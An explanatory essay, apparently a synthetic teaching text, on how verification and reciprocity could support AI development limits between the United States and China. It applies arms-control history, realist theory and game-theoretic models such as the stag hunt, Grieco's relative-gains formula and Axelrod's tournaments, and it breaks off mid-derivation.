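# Verification and reciprocity in international cooperation on AI between states that do not trust each other

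## Why states that want the same AI safeguards may still fail to agree

Verification and reciprocity are the two main means by which states that distrust each other try to make agreements hold. Verification is any process the parties to an agreement use to judge whether the others are complying with it. Monitoring is the narrower task of collecting the information for that judgement. Reciprocity means making one's own restraint depend on the other side's, and answering breaches in kind. Both come from arms control, which the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined as cooperation between potential enemies (Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). Researchers now ask whether the same means could support limits on advanced artificial intelligence, above all between the United States and China, which lead the field and distrust each other deeply.

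*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of such limits. The United States and China each run a national AI project, and after an accident frightens them both, they agree to restrict the largest new development efforts to gain time for safety work. Each then needs a way to confirm that the other has slowed down, but neither will accept a method that compromises its core interests, such as its survival, its military secrets and its freedom to defend itself.

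### What an AI agreement would have to govern

Developers train a modern AI model by running a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on a mass of data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running the finished model, to answer users or do other work, is a separate computation called inference. Both training and inference run on specialised chips in large data centres. "Compute" usually refers to these chips and the processing done on them.

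Regulating frontier AI is conceivable partly because the largest models take so many resources to build. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the largest models in 2025 required tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. But once a developer has released a model's weights to the public, other people can modify it on ordinary consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars. Under an agreement, states would therefore have a much better chance of detecting the development of a frontier model than later changes to a small or public one.

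Besides compute, a developer needs data and algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Both can be copied onto a drive and carried across a border undetected, and no inspector can establish how many copies exist. Inspectors can count chips, because chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's views, adds that large clusters are hard to hide, that a government can withhold chips from a buyer, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Counting them is still not easy. Harack and colleagues point out that the best consumer graphics chips come close to the specialised kind, that developers can spread one training run over several data centres, and that better algorithms extract more capability from the same hardware.

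Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. Gan lists three competing uses for the same chips: serving customers, training stronger models, and research that makes models safer. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use them too. The United States has already run into this problem with its export controls on high-end chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that these controls, which Washington aimed at military uses, also affect harmless ones.

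### The dangers rivals share

Rival states still have reasons to want limits on AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on safeguards built into chips, lists three outcomes of an uncontrolled race that would severely harm both sides: catastrophic misuse of AI, a great-power war, and a loss of human control over AI systems. Misuse includes terrorists obtaining a dangerous capability and using it against either country. War could start by accident, if an automated military system misinterprets what it detects and the other side responds. It could also start deliberately. Harack and colleagues raise a worry from the nuclear age, that a state may prefer to strike first if it sees its rival about to pull decisively ahead.

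States disagree about how large these dangers are, and no existing measurement could settle the question. The numbers in the literature are mostly assumptions. Gan's model, for example, gives unrestrained development a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, or 25 percent in a milder version, but he presents both figures as inputs to a scenario, not as estimates. The disagreement matters because what a government thinks it would gain by holding back depends largely on how great it thinks the danger is.

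### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Two companies that distrust each other can sign a contract because a court can enforce it, but states have no such court. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states rather than disorder. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a policy which would benefit every state if the others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not. Because states know this, they can all end up worse off even when every one of them would be content with the status quo.

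One obstacle is that a government may intend to keep a promise but be unable to bind its successors, so a rival also has to worry about leaders who have not yet taken office.

The other part is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. Jervis's main illustration is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that strong could also raid coasts and cut other states off from their trade and colonies. It therefore threatened them almost regardless of what Britain intended. Few military measures are purely defensive in the way that bars on a window are, and AI chips look worse than average in this respect. Other states may find it hard to distinguish a data centre that serves banks and hospitals from one that trains models for an air force, and the owner could switch it from one use to the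 other.

Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma make it worse. If they think their own build-up is obviously defensive, they read the other side's objections as proof of bad intent. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British governments of the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War had begun, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom concessions would satisfy. A theory of cooperation has to allow for rivals that really are aggressive.

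### Two games

States may fail to cooperate out of fear alone, or because they are also tempted to cheat. Two simple games from game theory illustrate these cases. In each game, states A and B choose at the same time whether to hold back on AI or to race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. The hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others lose the stag.

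| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

When two states want the same safeguards, both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If state A is sure that state B will hold back, A does best by holding back too, and it races only because it fears that B will.

The prisoner's dilemma swaps the top two payoffs, so racing while the other side holds back is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3.

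| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by holding back. If the two meet only once, more trust does not help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it. Repeated dealings can change that.

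Researchers disagree about which of the two describes AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that if building superintelligence carries a non-negligible chance of starting a war, losing control of the AI, or upending a state's own political system, the United States and China would each prefer that nobody build it. In Gan's model, mutual restraint also benefits both countries, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development, but each would still gain by advancing in secret.

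Which game a government is in seems to depend mainly on how it weighs the danger of the technology against the value of being ahead. A government is in a stag hunt if it expects a runaway system to ruin the winner along with the loser. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it considers the technology manageable and the lead decisive, and quite possibly also if it cares more about its advantage over the rival than about its own total gain. Two governments may even be playing different games with each other, which is why disagreement about the size of the dangers makes negotiation so difficult.

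### How much trust restraint needs

Even the friendlier game demands a good deal of trust. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. In the stag hunt above, holding back is worth 4 to A with probability *p* and nothing otherwise:

4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Racing is worth 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise:

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is the better choice only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. A government that sincerely prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will still race if it is only 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back, because it expects a payoff of 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back.

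Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give the general rule. They set the value of mutual peace at 1 and of mutual conflict at 0. A state that strikes at a peaceful rival gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the state on the receiving end gets −*l*. Each side fears that the other may be a "bad type" that behaves aggressively no matter what. Peace is possible only if the probability of facing such a type is no higher than

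(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

On their scale, the stag hunt above has *g* = 1/2 and *l* = 1, so the rule allows mistrust of up to 1/3, the same answer as before. The condition must hold for both states. If A has no doubt about B's good intentions but B suspects A, B will race, and A will foresee this and race too.

Now suppose that A can find out early that B is cheating. A then restarts its own programme before it has fallen far behind, so the outcome in which A alone held back is worth 1 to it instead of 0. Holding back now yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Checks can stand in for trust in this way because they reduce what A loses if it has misjudged B, even though B is no more reliable than before. Jervis similarly argues that states that can withstand being cheated once can wait and see, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace.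 How long an AI power can wait depends on its lead. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely.

Early discovery probably also reduces what a cheat gains. If A responds so soon that B gets only 2 from racing against a restrained rival, and the same holds with the roles reversed, the threshold drops further, to 1/3. The effect matters even more in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone achieves nothing. Once discovery and a prompt response reduce the cheat's payoff below 3, mutual restraint becomes each side's best outcome and the game turns into a stag hunt. Checks have these effects only if states act on what they find.

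Good information can also let states move one after the other. Suppose A goes first and B sees what A has done before deciding. Racing now brings A only 2, since B will race in reply, while holding back brings 4 if B is well-disposed. A therefore needs only a 1/2 probability that B is well-disposed to justify holding back. But B may mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call misperception. If B misreads A's restraint one time in ten and answers by racing, the threshold rises to about 0.56. At one time in four it returns to 2/3, the same as when both states move together, and at higher error rates moving in turn is worse than moving together.

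Verification does not guarantee restraint. When the two states choose simultaneously, mutual racing remains a stable outcome of the stag hunt however well they think of each other, because a state that expects its rival to race should race too. Checks can make cooperation a reasonable choice, but the two governments still have to coordinate on it. Jervis observed that even a perfect inspection system cannot rule out that the other side will turn aggressive later, though it can calm immediate fears and give warning.

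### Checking from outside and checking with help

States can check on each other in two ways. Unilateral verification needs no help from the state being checked. Satellites photograph its construction sites, and intelligence services recruit its officials or break into its networks. Diplomats call the remote methods, such as satellites, national technical means. Cooperative verification needs both sides to take an active part. Harack and colleagues call the state trying to show its compliance the Prover and the state examining the evidence the Verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each country is both.

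States can sometimes verify an agreement without each other's help. The naval powers that limited their fleets at the Washington conference in the early 1920s did not use cooperative verification because they thought it infeasible to build up a navy in secret. With AI, outside observation can reveal a new data centre or the power lines that feed it, but it cannot reliably show what the thousands of chips inside are computing from day to day. Many of the proposed limits apply to those computations, so verifying compliance requires help from the state being checked.

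How much verification states demand depends on how much an undetected breach would harm them. Harack and colleagues compare two treaties. Governments spent decades solving the problem of verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention before they concluded it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, in part because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect a major AI agreement to resemble the chemical case, with states demanding a high degree of certainty before they commit.

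## The realist case against cooperating on AI

With good enough verification, a state can find out whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but it may still end up weaker than that rival even if both comply fully. Realists, who hold that anarchy forces states to put their own security and power first, were making this point long before anyone proposed limits on AI.

Realists accept that states sometimes cooperate. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, writes that rivals as well as allies strike deals, and gives the arms control agreements of the Cold War as an example. But he denies that cooperation ever frees states from competing for security. A state may hold back from a deal because it fears that the other side will gain more or will cheat.

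Verification mostly addresses the fear of cheating. Liberal institutionalists, whom realists such as Mearsheimer were arguing against, think that cheating is the main obstacle to cooperation and that rules and organisations can overcome it. If the realists are right, even perfect inspection would not address a state's other worry, that its rival will gain more from cooperation than it does.

### Defensive and offensive realism

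Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. Defensive realists think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power, and that a sensible state has little reason to try to overturn it. Offensive realists think a state should add to its power whenever the circumstances are right, because the strongest state is the safest. Glaser, a leading defensive realist, describes Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) as the fullest statement of offensive realism.

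Neither camp needs to assume that states are greedy. Mearsheimer assumes that states want only to survive, and argues that their situation still pushes them into aggression. He classes Kenneth Waltz and Joseph Grieco, the two realists most closely associated with the worry about unequal gains, as defensive realists.

Defensive and offensive realists would probably judge an AI agreement differently. A defensive realist in either Washington or Beijing would be satisfied with a limit that kept the United States and China roughly where they stand, provided that each could verify the other's compliance. An offensive realist in the leading country would rather extend the lead, and would sign mainly if he doubted that his country could keep it.

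### Who gains more

A state's relative gains from a deal are what it gains compared with its rival. Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states considering a deal have to ask which of them will gain more, because that state may later use its larger share against the other. Grieco used this argument against the liberal institutionalists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state will turn down or leave a deal if its partner is gaining more, however large its own gains are.

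Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − *k*(W − V)

U is what the deal is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's. The coefficient *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Suppose that a deal brings state A a gain of 3 and state B a gain of 5. Then for A

U = 3 − 2*k*

If having no deal is worth 0, A accepts the deal if *k* is below 1.5 and refuses if *k* is above 1.5. At *k* = 1 the deal is worth 1 to A, and at *k* = 2 it is worth −1, even though A would still gain 3 by signing. Grieco thought *k* is above zero even between allies, and it is presumably much higher between rivals.

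Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepts the realist premises but finds two faults in Grieco's reasoning. First, Grieco's formula is milder than the claim it is supposed to express. If A gains 25, B gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is positive, so A should sign a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much. Second, Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself, because the alternative is worse.

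The missing alternative, having no agreement, matters a great deal for AI. A should refuse the deal that is worth −1 to it at *k* = 2 if having no agreement is worth 0, but accept it if having no agreement is worth −4. A government that expects an uncontrolled race to go badly can therefore want to sign even if it is very jealous of its rival's gains.

The two sides can also change how they divide the gains. If B gives up 1 unit to A, each gets 4, the gap disappears, and *k* no longer has any effect. The worry about relative gains therefore rules out lopsided deals more than deals in general, and Mearsheimer similarly expects rivals to reach agreements that roughly reflect the distribution of power. The hard part with AI would be deciding what counts as an even division. The country with more chips would give up more under a shared ceiling on computing power but keep its lead if both froze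 their stocks at today's level, and each government could call the version that favours it fair.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a university teacher of international relations, goes further, arguing that when states bargain over something they can divide, such as territory or market access, every gain is relative because a better share for one is a worse share for the other. The essay's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed. India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit that did not change the division. An AI agreement would probably involve both a division and a shared benefit. It would settle how far each side may go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and it might lower the risk of disaster for both.

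### How relative gains change the game

Grieco's formula can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt of the previous section, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state, and racing against a restrained rival was worth 3 to the racer and 0 to the rival. Mutual restraint is still worth 4 under the formula, because there is no gap. Racing alone is now worth 3 + 3*k*, which exceeds 4 once *k* is above 1/3. With *k* = 1 the table becomes:

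| Stag hunt with *k* = 1 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −3, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −3 | 2, 2 |

Two governments may both rank mutual restraint as the best outcome when they count only their own gains. But if each cares enough about gaining more than the other, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up racing.

Verification makes this less likely. In the earlier example, early discovery and a quick response cut the cheat's payoff to 2 and raised the victim's to 1. Racing alone is then worth 2 + *k*, so a state is tempted to cheat only if *k* is above 2, six times the previous threshold. Checks therefore reduce the problem of relative gains by shrinking the lead that a cheat can win, but they do not prevent a gap from opening while both sides comply.

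Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. But he argues that realists exaggerate the problem, in part because a concern for relative gains matters much less if the states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma. How much less depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt above, a fairly small *k* was enough to prevent cooperation. But if racing were so dangerous that it was worth only 1 to the racer whatever the other state did, racing alone would be worth 1 + *k*, and a state would prefer it to mutual restraint only if *k* exceeded 3.

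Snidal is better known for arguing that the problem fades as the number of competitors grows. Adding a third state, C, to the earlier example shows why. A gains 3 from a deal with B, B gains 5, and C stays outside and gains nothing. A falls 2 behind B but moves 3 ahead of C. If A compares its gain with the average of its two rivals' gains, 2.5, it comes out ahead by 0.5, so the deal is worth signing at any value of *k*. If A stays out while B and C cooperate, it risks falling behind both.

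If there is no third state C, whatever A loses to B it loses to the only competitor it cares about. Snidal himself expects relative gains to matter most when a few states dominate. His reply is therefore weakest for the United States and China, as long as each regards the other as its only serious rival in AI. It would be stronger if both began to worry about a third developer.

Lieshout points out that in a small group it is easier to notice when a member fails to do its part. Two powers may therefore find it easier than ten would to see whether the terms of an agreement are being kept, though they may also find it harder to agree on those terms.

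Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asks what determines *k*, the weight a state gives to relative gains. Realists and institutionalists had mostly traced their disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell builds a simple game in which the concern for relative gains changes with the constraints states face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws on this and a later article by Powell to argue that if states care about relative gains because their surroundings are dangerous, the strength of that concern must be explained rather than assumed.

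This seems to be the better of the two replies for AI, because it holds for two states as well as for ten. A government should worry about its rival's larger share only as far as the rival could turn it into a threat. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a review of what states want from arms control, mentions scholars who think that nuclear weapons have made the rest of the military balance between great powers largely superfluous. If they are right, an American or Chinese lead in AI would be less frightening than a lead in battleships once was, and *k* should be fairly low. If AI could help one side find the other's submarines or disable its missile forces, *k* should be high. Powell's reply does not settle which is true, but it makes the dispute depend on military technology rather than on human nature.

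### Intentions that no state can be sure of

Mearsheimer's 1994 argument assumes that the international system is anarchic, that every state has some ability to hurt the others, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want above all to survive, and that they think strategically about how to do it. None of these five assumptions implies aggression by itself, but Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear each other, rely on themselves, and seek as much relative power as they can get.

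Realists assume that a state cannot be completely certain of another's intentions, and that those intentions can change, so a state that is friendly today may be hostile tomorrow. Mearsheimer gives the example of German reunification, when Britain and France immediately began thinking about the dangers of a united Germany, even though they had been West Germany's allies for almost forty-five years. He adds that mistakes are especially serious in military matters, where weapons can shift the balance of power so quickly that a state that cheats may get the chance to inflict a decisive defeat.

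Inspection cannot rule out such a change, but states rarely need certainty. In the stag hunt, a state should hold back if it is two-thirds sure that its rival will too, or one-third sure if it can catch cheating early. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that the assumption of uncertainty is either untenable or too weak to support Mearsheimer's conclusions, depending on how one reads it. He traces the problem to the idea that survival is an absolute goal. If it were, states could not ignore even a tiny chance of attack. But governments have limited resources and accept some risk to their security in return for other things.

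Jervis offers a way round the problem of intentions, since what a state has built may be easier to judge than what it plans. In his 1978 article he argues that the security dilemma eases under two conditions. One is that defence has the advantage over offence. The other is that a state preparing to defend itself looks different from a state preparing to attack. Combining them gives four possible worlds:

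| | Defensive and offensive preparations look alike | They look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | The most dangerous world: states that arm for safety alarm each other, and it pays to strike first | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but an attacker may still succeed |
| **Defence has the advantage** | States alarm each other, but they can all be fairly safe at once | The safest world: a state can protect itself without threatening anyone |

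AI probably belongs on the left of this table today, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders is less clear, and the answer may differ between, say, cyber operations and missile defence. Verification could move states towards the right side of the table. If each side could confirm that the other's chips were being used to serve customers rather than to train a much stronger model, it would have some evidence of the threat it faced without guessing at the other's motives.

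*The Purposes of Arms Control* lists the objections scholars have raised to Jervis's way of sorting weapons, among them that most weapons serve both purposes and that governments find it too hard to tell which purpose a rival has in mind. Both objections are more serious for AI because it is a general-purpose technology. A model that finds flaws in software can help a state repair its own networks or break into someone else's.

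### Restraint as self-help

Charles Glaser answers this case from within realism in "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help" (1994/95). He accepts the realist premise of self-help, that each state must look after its own security, but denies that it has to mean competition. A state that races may lose, or may frighten its rival into becoming more dangerous. If these risks are greater than the risk of being cheated, a selfish state should choose restraint.

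In the stag hunt, if the race is more dangerous, so that mutual racing is worth 1 to each state instead of 2, a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. The threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because mutual racing is now a worse outcome, even though the rival is no more trustworthy.

Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, responds to the book that Glaser developed from the article. He sees little value in the idea of an offence-defence balance and does not believe that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. But he sets these objections aside and asks what would follow if Glaser were right. Glaser's theory is about what rational states should do, yet defensive realists themselves say that great powers have often behaved recklessly. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that ended in their destruction. Glaser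 does not explain how leaders would come to think differently.

Mearsheimer then argues that the first states to take Glaser's advice will be surrounded by others that have not. A rational state in that position cannot count on deterrence, because a reckless opponent may attack against its own interest, and it cannot count on its allies to arrive in time. Mearsheimer concludes that its best protection is to be much stronger than every other state. He even says that preventive war should be a serious option against a rising power that might one day foolishly try to dominate the system.

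This is a powerful objection to one side holding back alone, but a weaker one to an agreement under which both hold back and each can check the other. The two countries' leaders could make such an agreement without becoming defensive realists. They would only have to prefer it to what they expected without it, as Mearsheimer accepts the superpowers did several times during the Cold War. His reckless opponent also resembles the "bad type" in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which peace is possible if that type is unlikely enough.

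Mearsheimer's argument still supports one condition for an AI agreement. Since intentions can change, a state should not accept restraint that it could not undo in time if its rival turned hostile. Offensive realists would add that a lead is worth more than any amount of warning. Glaser would reply that pursuing a lead is one of the things most likely to turn a rival hostile. They disagree about whether racing weakens the other side faster than it makes it more dangerous, and there is little evidence yet about this for AI.

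### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is available only when states do not need it. States need it when they might go to war with each other, but the hostility that makes war possible also prevents them from agreeing on anything important. States that get on well can agree easily, but they have little to fear from each other.

Applied to AI, the paradox would mean that the United States and China can agree on minor things but not on the limits that would matter. Recent experience with nuclear weapons gives it some support. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) thinks the great powers have shown little interest in new agreements because nothing comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis has happened in recent years, so their leaders do not feel the danger of having none. Each side also hopes to trade arms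 control for concessions on other matters. A Russian official, for instance, might want to hold it back for negotiations over Ukraine. And if a government seems too eager, the other side may demand more in return. Weisiger suggests that China handles its hotline with Washington by the same logic, because the more Americans stress the hotline's importance, the more resolve China shows by not answering.

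These obstacles do not prove, however, that hostile states cannot reach an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows how they have done so. It distinguishes three aims of governments in arms control: disarmament, stability (meaning fewer weapons that reward striking first), and advantage over the other side. Governments can gain an advantage through stricter limits on the rival, or through equal limits on a technology that would have helped the rival more. A government seeking an advantage does not need to like or trust its rival to sign, because it expects to compete better under the agreement than without it.

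The naval agreements between the world wars worked partly like this. The United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan, and the Washington treaty of 1922 also limited fortified bases in the Pacific, which made it harder for any of the parties to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, is a stronger example because the parties were still enemies. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and American advantage in negotiating it. People who wanted different things from the treaty could support the same text, in part because they expected their benefits to arrive at different times.

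Both sides of an agreement can expect an advantage if they disagree about the future or care about different things. A government that thinks its strength lies in using AI throughout its economy might gladly accept limits on training ever larger models, while its rival might accept them because it expects to lead in whatever remains legal. Disagreement about where AI is going could make such a bargain easier, though it otherwise hampers negotiation.

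A follower of Gray could answer that such agreements do not prevent the wars that people hoped they would prevent. Germany and Japan sought an advantage by cheating as well as by negotiating, and the interwar talks did not stop the Second World War. This is fair, but it is a weaker claim than the paradox, because agreements between enemies can fail to keep the peace and still be available and sometimes useful. The paradox is also difficult to test, because one can always claim that rivals who reached an agreement did not need it, though this is hard to maintain about two nuclear-armed superpowers in 1972.

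### What AI changes

All of these arguments are older than modern AI, and three features of the technology affect how well they apply. One is that a lead may compound. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht observes that researchers increasingly find that their models help them develop better models faster, and that some see this as the start of AI improving itself. If so, a small gap today could become a large one. Suppose that B's advantage of 2 in the earlier deal grows by half each year while A's own gain stays at 3. At first, A would have to refuse the deal only if its *k* were above 1.5. After four years the gap is about 10, and A would have to refuse if its *k* were above roughly 0.3.

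However, if leads also compound without an agreement, the state that is behind has more reason to want one and the leader has less. How long a lead would last is also uncertain, because weights and algorithms can be copied. A leader whose advances soon leak to its rival gains much less from racing than it would if its lead compounded.

The general usefulness of AI mostly strengthens the realist case. A limit on battleships affected navies but not the rest of the economy. Scott Singer points out in the same article that American AI companies have become central collaborators in national security, despite a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in 2026. Any limit on what these companies may build therefore also limits what the armed forces can use. Each government has to estimate the effect on its economy and its military together, which makes it easy to suspect that the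 other side got the better deal.

The shared danger gives states a reason to cooperate. In Grieco's formula, *k* multiplies the difference between what the two states get. A catastrophe that hurts both equally adds nothing to that difference, so even a state that cares greatly about its relative position counts the loss in full. Suppose an uncontrolled race has a probability *q* of ending in a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 20, and an agreement would remove this danger entirely. Going without an agreement is then worth −20*q* to A. With *k* = 2 the deal was worth −1 to A, so A should sign if *q* is above 5 percent. With *k* = 5 the deal is worth −7, and A should sign only if *q* is above 35 percent.

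A realist who thinks *q* is high has reason to hold back, because realism holds that states want survival most. Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt is close to Glaser's position in this respect. But a realist who thinks *q* is tiny, or that his own country would handle the technology safely and the rival would not, has reason to race. The worry about relative gains fades as more states join in, but if any one developer can cause the disaster, every additional racer makes it more likely.

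Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed persuaded when the leaders of several major AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. Leicht reports that President Trump had indicated he was not interested. China's foreign ministry described the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering. Singer attributes this partly to fierce opposition to possible American containment of China's economic development, which is a worry about relative gains. He also raises the corresponding American worry that China could gain ground while American companies slowed down.

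Singer's forecast fits Powell's view that such concerns depend on circumstances, though neither Singer nor Leicht writes as a realist. Singer thinks China's reaction probably does not reflect a permanent stance and may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Weisiger's account of the nuclear case suggests some caution about this forecast. The Cuban Missile Crisis made the danger of nuclear war clear, but it is not obvious that later scares, such as the Able Archer exercise of 1983, made governments much more willing to negotiate. A frightening incident with an AI system could make both sides want an agreement, or it could convince one side that frightening the other is an effective tactic.

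## Reciprocity: restraint that depends on the other side's restraint

Whatever their reasons for signing an agreement, two rival governments may each be tempted to cheat on it. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, nothing deters a state from cheating. But the United States and China will keep dealing with each other, so a state that cheats will have to face its rival's response. Reciprocity relies on the prospect of that response to make restraint worthwhile, even for governments that care only about themselves.

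### How repetition sustains restraint

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, for temptation, is what a state gets by racing while its rival holds back. R, the reward, is what each gets when both hold back, and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both race. S, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets by holding back while its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. Theorists usually also require 2R to exceed T + S, so that the two states cannot do better by taking turns at cheating than by both holding back. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in his experiments, and the examples below use the same numbers.

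Suppose state B holds back until state A cheats, then races in every round after that. A gets 3 a round as long as it holds back. If it cheats, it gets 5 once and 1 a round after that. Over two rounds, A gets 6 either way, but over four rounds it gets 12 by holding back and only 8 by cheating. A therefore has reason to hold back even if it neither likes B nor fears a court, as long as it expects enough further rounds and cares about them.

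This reasoning fails if both states know which round is the last. Neither can punish cheating in the last round, so both race in it. Since they will race then anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Robert Keohane points out in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) that even a little uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity worthwhile despite a known end. Still, an AI race might have something like a last round. If both governments became convinced that one of them would build a decisive system in 2030, the promise of cooperation in 2031 would give them little reason to hold back.

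### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to find out which strategy does best when the game repeats. Each program played a long series of rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The simplest of the 14 entries, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) reports that the top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never cheated first, or at least not until the last few moves.

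Axelrod opened his second tournament to the public, told entrants the results of the first, and hid the length of the matches. Tit for tat won again, against 62 other programs. But the best degree of forgiveness depended on which other programs were competing. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two breaches in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which works like tit for tat but has extra routines for escaping cycles of retaliation, won most of the others. The field suited tit for tat. Entrants had read about the first tournament, many wrote programs that cooperate well with tit for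 tat, and 75 percent of all moves were cooperative. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 programs, tit for tat fell out of the top 16. Computer-trained programs took most of the leading places, partly by exploiting weak opponents.

Tit for tat can never outscore the opponent it is playing, because it never cheats more often than the opponent does, and this matters a good deal for the argument about relative gains. It wins tournaments by doing fairly well with everybody. A government with one serious rival cannot make up its losses to that rival by doing well with others, so its case for tit for tat has to rest on the value of mutual restraint. Tit for tat also loses little to a cheat, at most 5 points in a whole match, because it retaliates in the next round, but rival AI powers may not be able to respond that fast.

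Crescenzi and colleagues report that reciprocity does very well in models and laboratory experiments, but that the evidence that states practise it is mixed. Goldstein and Freeman are more optimistic. In *Three Way Street*, they studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989 and found that reciprocity worked, with relations improving overall despite partial setbacks. Joanne Gowa, reviewing Axelrod's book in *International Organization* (1986), objected that the game leaves out what happens inside states. Her point applies to AI, where a company or ministry that the government does not fully control might commit the breach.

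### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the tournaments, each player saw every move immediately, but a secret training run might go unnoticed for months. The effect of this delay can be calculated exactly.

Let δ (delta) be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. A payoff one period away then counts δ times its value, and a payoff two periods away counts δ² times. A state that holds back for ever gets

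R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Now suppose that it cheats, that the breach stays hidden for *k* periods, and that its rival then races permanently. The cheat gets T for *k* periods and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^*k*) + Pδ^*k*] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T − δ^*k*(T − P), or

δ^*k* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

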